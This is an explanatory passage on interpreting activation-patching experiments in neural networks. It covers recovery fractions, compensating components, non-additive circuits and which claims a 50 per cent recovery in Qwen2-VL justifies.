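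With a single row to predict, the sequence had 265 positions. Restoring the last one, which stood for the missing value, recovered 100 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring any other position recovered almost nothing. With 64 rows to predict, the sequence had 328 positions, and restoring any one of them recovered a small amount at most. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the computation can't be traced to one position when the result is an average over many rows.

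The model may still have worked the same way in both tests. If each row's prediction depends mainly on that row's own position, a perfect repair of one row in 64 raises the average by only about 1.6 per cent. In the larger test, the gap between the good and bad runs was also too small to give a valid fraction at any layer. Before concluding that a mechanism is diffuse, an experimenter should check that the patch covers every item that enters the average.

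Other results in the study do suggest that the information is spread out. In the task with fifty features, patching any single group of features recovered almost nothing, because the model has to add up all fifty before squaring the sum. For the simpler formula, replacing the whole residual stream recovered about 100 per cent at every layer.

In the caption task, the record of which objects the caption has covered may be spread over the tokens of eight descriptions. Correcting one description would then repair only the errors that come from that object. In Qwen2-VL, heads just after layer 18 may also add the recipient's weak signal to the inserted prototype. Enlarging the patch in steps can test these possibilities, for example by going from layer 18 alone to layers 18 to 21, or from the final token to the caption tokens as well. At each step, an equally large patch at unrelated sites shows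 how much of the change comes from size alone. Patching a head together with its residual input also enlarges the patch, and this revealed the effects of heads that seemed inactive when patched alone.

### A second fault further on

Even if the patch restores the right position perfectly, the model may still misread the colour or shape there. The attention of the feature retrieval heads can show this. If they attend to the right object after the patch and the answer is still wrong, better positional information can't fix the error in that run.

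The experimenter can then add a second repair that forces these heads to attend only to the image patches of the correct object. If the positional patch recovers 50 per cent, and adding forced attention raises this to 90 per cent, then much of the loss left after the positional patch would come from attention that spreads to neighbouring objects even when the position ID is good. If forced attention adds nothing, the fault is probably in the values that the heads collect or in later processing.

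### Components that compensate

Later parts of a model sometimes make up for damage to earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70 per cent of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation in many models, but described it as imperfect and noisy, varying widely between heads.

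Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on in response to damage. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the total effect on the answer. They varied the core's signal with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its ordinary value, at $\lambda = -1$ the value it takes for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 the midpoint. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer followed a straight line:

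$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Components with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose the core in the undamaged model and oppose it less when an experimenter weakens it. The resulting recovery comes from coupling that existed before the intervention, even though it looks like a rescue. The evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, so it may not extend to positional signals.

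The difference between a counterweight and a true backup matters in a repair experiment. A counterweight doesn't distort the recovery fraction, because it shrinks the patch's gain and the gap between the good and bad runs by the same proportion. If the core signal is 1 in the good run and 0.2 in the bad one, and a counterweight cancels 40 per cent of it, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.12. A patch that raises the bad run's signal to 0.6 produces an output of 0.36. That is a recovery of 50 per cent, the same as the fraction of the signal that the patch restored.

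A backup that switches on in the bad run can badly distort a partial recovery. Suppose that the main signal contributes 1 to the output in the good run and 0 in the bad run, where a backup contributes 0.7. If a patch restores half of the main signal and this switches off the backup, the output falls to 0.5. The recovery is then (0.5 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or −67 per cent, even though the patch moved the main signal in the right direction.

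Mannes and colleagues found that models can compensate for the loss of a specifically positional signal. They switched off RoPE's rotations in the first six layers of four image models and left them on in the last six. By the last layer, the models had rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the spatial structure, where 0 is a model with no positional signal and 100 is the intact model. Particular heads did much of the rebuilding. In three of the models, also removing the rotations from the most important of these heads in the later layers lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points. The same removal lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points when the early layers kept their rotations.

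Later layers could also replace the inserted position with one they compute from the recipient run. A probe for the target's cell, applied at each layer after the patch, would show this. If the probe decodes the inserted cell at layer 18 but the unpatched run's cell at layer 21, later layers are overwriting the inserted position, and patching those layers too should raise recovery.

### Why fractions don't add up

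A positional recovery of 50 per cent does not imply that other causes account for the remaining 50 per cent, as two hypothetical circuits show. Suppose that shared features damage both the position ID at the final token and the keys of the image patches. An AND circuit requires both to be intact, while an OR circuit requires only one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, in which each contributes separately.

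| Intervention | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the position ID in a bad run | 0% recovered | 100% recovered | 50% recovered |
| Restore the keys in a bad run | 0% recovered | 100% recovered | 50% recovered |
| Restore both in a bad run | 100% recovered | 100% recovered | 100% recovered |
| Damage the position ID in a good run | 100% lost | 0% lost | 50% lost |
| Damage the keys in a good run | 100% lost | 0% lost | 50% lost |

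The two separate recoveries add up to 0 per cent in the AND circuit, 100 per cent in the ADDER and 200 per cent in the OR circuit. An AND circuit can also give a total of 50 per cent if the keys are damaged in half of the failed runs and intact in the other half. The positional patch would then repair all the runs with intact keys and no others.

Real models show both departures from simple addition. In one of the image models, keeping the rotations only in the last six layers preserved 71 per cent of the spatial structure, and keeping them only in the first six preserved 48 per cent. These add up to 119 per cent, and the total in another model was 135 per cent, so the early and late layers have partly overlapping effects. In the models of Ahmad and colleagues that had two core neurons, slightly weakening both together changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from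 weakening each one separately.

To divide a gap between two causes, an experimenter therefore has to repair each cause alone and then both together. If the joint recovery differs from the sum of the two separate recoveries, the gap can't be correctly divided into shares, and the report should give all three numbers.

### Restoring a signal and damaging it

The table also shows that restoring a signal and damaging it can give very different results, because restoring tests whether the signal is sufficient and damaging tests whether the model needs it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that both methods can find all parts of ADDER circuits, but of the two, only restoring can do so for OR circuits and only damaging can do so for AND circuits.

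Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Damaging either word, the head or the neuron stops the circuit from producing "Prize". When random words replace the whole prompt, only restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's value from the original run already includes the effects of both words and the head. Similarly, a large recovery at layer 18 of Qwen2-VL doesn't show that the fault arises there, since it could arise at the caption tokens many layers earlier.

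The reverse experiment for binding errors would take the outputs of the ID selection heads from failed low-entropy runs and insert them into high-entropy runs with the target in the same cell. Individual runs are better donors than an average, because averaging could remove the blur the experiment is meant to transfer.

If restoring the signal recovers half of the gap and damaging it reproduces the whole gap, the position ID is necessary, but something else must also be right, as in an AND circuit. If restoring it recovers nearly all of the gap and damaging it reproduces little, the model has another way to find the object in easy images. If restoring and damaging each account for about half of the gap, a reasonable first guess is that the position ID and something else contribute separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with removal, fresh prompts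 and patches of unrelated states, because redundant circuits and incompatible donor values can make a single patch misleading.

### What a recovery of 50 per cent justifies

The result for Qwen2-VL on the 3×3 grid supports some descriptions and not others.

| Wording | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Inserting the right cell's prototype at layer 18 raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94, about half of the way to 0.99." | Yes | It names the patch, the site and both conditions. |
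| "Some of the errors could still be corrected at layer 18." | Yes | The patched model gave right answers that the unpatched model had got wrong. |
| "Poor position IDs cause some of the errors." | With controls | Prototypes for wrong cells should repair fewer errors, and the signal should be worse in failed runs than in successful ones. |
| "Poor position IDs cause half of the errors." | No | The fraction divides by the gap and not by the number of errors, and it hides answers that the patch broke. |
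| "The other half of the gap has nothing to do with position." | No | The prototype may be imprecise, the site may have limited control, or later layers may undo the repair. |
| "Position matters as much as all other causes together." | No | Separate recoveries need not add up to 100 per cent. |
| "Layer 18 holds half of the positional information." | No | The fraction measures accuracy, and a small change in a signal can change many answers or none. |
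| "Training the model to form better position IDs would close half of the gap." | No | The patch supplied the target's place, which a trained model would have to find by itself. |
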